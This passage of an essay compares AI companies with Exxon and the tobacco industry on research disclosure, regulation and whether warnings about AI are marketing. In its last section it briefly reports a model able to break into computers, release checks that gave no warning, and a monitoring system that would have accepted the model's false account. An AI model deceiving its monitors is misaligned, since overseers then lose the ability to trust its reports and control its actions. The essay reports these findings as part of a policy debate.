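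Casper and colleagues also quote Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, who object that there are no past data with which to calibrate estimates of the risk from human-level AI. This is a serious difference from the climate case, where Exxon's modellers could calculate warming from known physics and later measurements could prove them right or wrong. Casper and colleagues reply with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A record without disasters can make engineers complacent, and Challenger's led them to neglect safety warnings.

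"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" makes a more modest proposal than its historical comparison suggests. It accepts that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone "substantive" regulation, which restricts what developers may do with their systems, but not process regulation, which governs how developers work, because process rules produce the missing evidence. It lists 15 examples of such rules and measures, including registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. By its count, the United States had only one in place in February 2025, a government institute for AI. California's SB 53 has since added several at state level.

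Seventeen researchers had called for evidence-based policy in an article the year before, and Casper and colleagues criticise them for not mentioning that five of them had ties to AI businesses. That omission is a good reason to read the article carefully. But the seventeen demanded strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and they also called for a registry and incident reports. The two sides seem to disagree less than their language suggests about the rules that would inform the public soonest.

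Casper and colleagues also point out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because opponents can use the documents in court. The lawsuits against ExxonMobil may well strengthen that advice, since plaintiffs are using the company's own research against it. An AI company that follows the advice could leave its staff free to publish but with much less to disclose. Mandatory risk assessments would help, because a company could no longer protect itself by keeping no records.

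*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares the technology industry with tobacco instead. Cigarette companies set up a research council that eventually boasted of almost 2,600 papers and more than $130 million in grants. The council funded much sound science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the companies cited the council's work to juries as proof that they had acted responsibly. Google has similarly boasted of publishing more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, and ExxonMobil answered its critics with a list of its climate papers.

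Abdalla and Abdalla admit that their analogy between tobacco and technology companies is imperfect. They don't claim that technology companies are deliberately trying to influence universities, because the tobacco companies' intentions came to light only through lawsuits. The research also differs in content, since AI companies have published a lot about how their own models might cause harm, while the tobacco council mostly avoided studying the harms of its industry's products. In any of these industries, a long list of papers proves little about a company until someone checks what the papers are about.

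### An imaginary statement from ExxonMobil

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) invented an ExxonMobil statement to explain what bothered him about a real statement by OpenAI. In it, the company says that it cares deeply about the climate, has listened to the leading environmentalists and will do everything they want "in the future, when climate change starts to be a real threat". An environmentalist would like the tone but wonder why the company was still pumping oil. He thought OpenAI was likewise promising to be careful later while carrying on as usual.

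Alexander himself raises the best objection to the comparison. Every additional half degree of warming does harm, but AI might be harmless until it reaches a certain level of ability, so a company could reasonably sell chatbots now and worry later. He answers that even harmless products leave less time to prepare for dangerous ones. A forecasting site had moved its estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. If that change was right, though he suspected it was too large, researchers had eight years left to learn to control AI instead of twenty. OpenAI argued that society adapts better to gradual releases than to one sudden leap, but Alexander replied that the releases were coming much too fast for anyone to adapt between them.

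Since then, OpenAI has interrupted its usual business at least once, when it paused training in September 2026. The pause went further than anything Alexander's imaginary oil company did, but fell far short of the change he had in mind. He had also asked who would decide when the promised conditions had arrived. That question is still unresolved at Anthropic, which disagrees with METR about whether a warning threshold has been crossed, and the public cannot see most of METR's best evidence.

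Alexander's comparison is about keeping promises, while staff-driven transparency is about disclosure. The two are connected when a company promises to act once a danger appears, because that promise is worth little unless outsiders can find out that the danger has appeared.

### Whether alarming papers are advertising

Some critics suspect AI companies of doing the opposite of what Exxon did and exaggerating danger because it sells. Alexander quotes the writer Brian Chau, who argues that a company can't easily call itself exciting and be believed, but can get the same effect by warning that its products might take over the world. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) mostly sees parallels with tobacco and oil, but she concedes that some AI leaders do highlight the risks. Her cynical explanation is that they may want regulators to see them as the only people able to solve the problem, and so let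 them help write the rules.

Warnings about the dangers of AI are probably not just marketing, or more of the industry would use them. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have mostly dismissed such fears, though their companies also profit from excitement about AI. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. He has sounded more relaxed at times since then, which is hard to explain if alarm attracted customers.

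The details of the publications don't look much like advertising either. A company might like to tell customers that its model is powerful enough to break into computers, but it gains much less by adding that its checks before release gave no warning, or that one of its monitoring systems would have accepted the model's false account. In August 2026 Anthropic also described its research speed less dramatically in public than in its private report, which is the opposite of what a company would do if it wanted to sound as formidable as possible.

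Still, the suspicion could be right about some papers, and a sincere warning can also help sales. But motive is a poor guide to accuracy. Exxon wanted its climate research partly for public relations, and the forecasts were still good. A better test of an alarming result is whether other people can reproduce it. Similarly, EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. Britain's AI Security Institute saw similar misbehaviour when it tested Mythos 5 itself. However, nobody outside a company can run such a test on its unreleased models without its permission.
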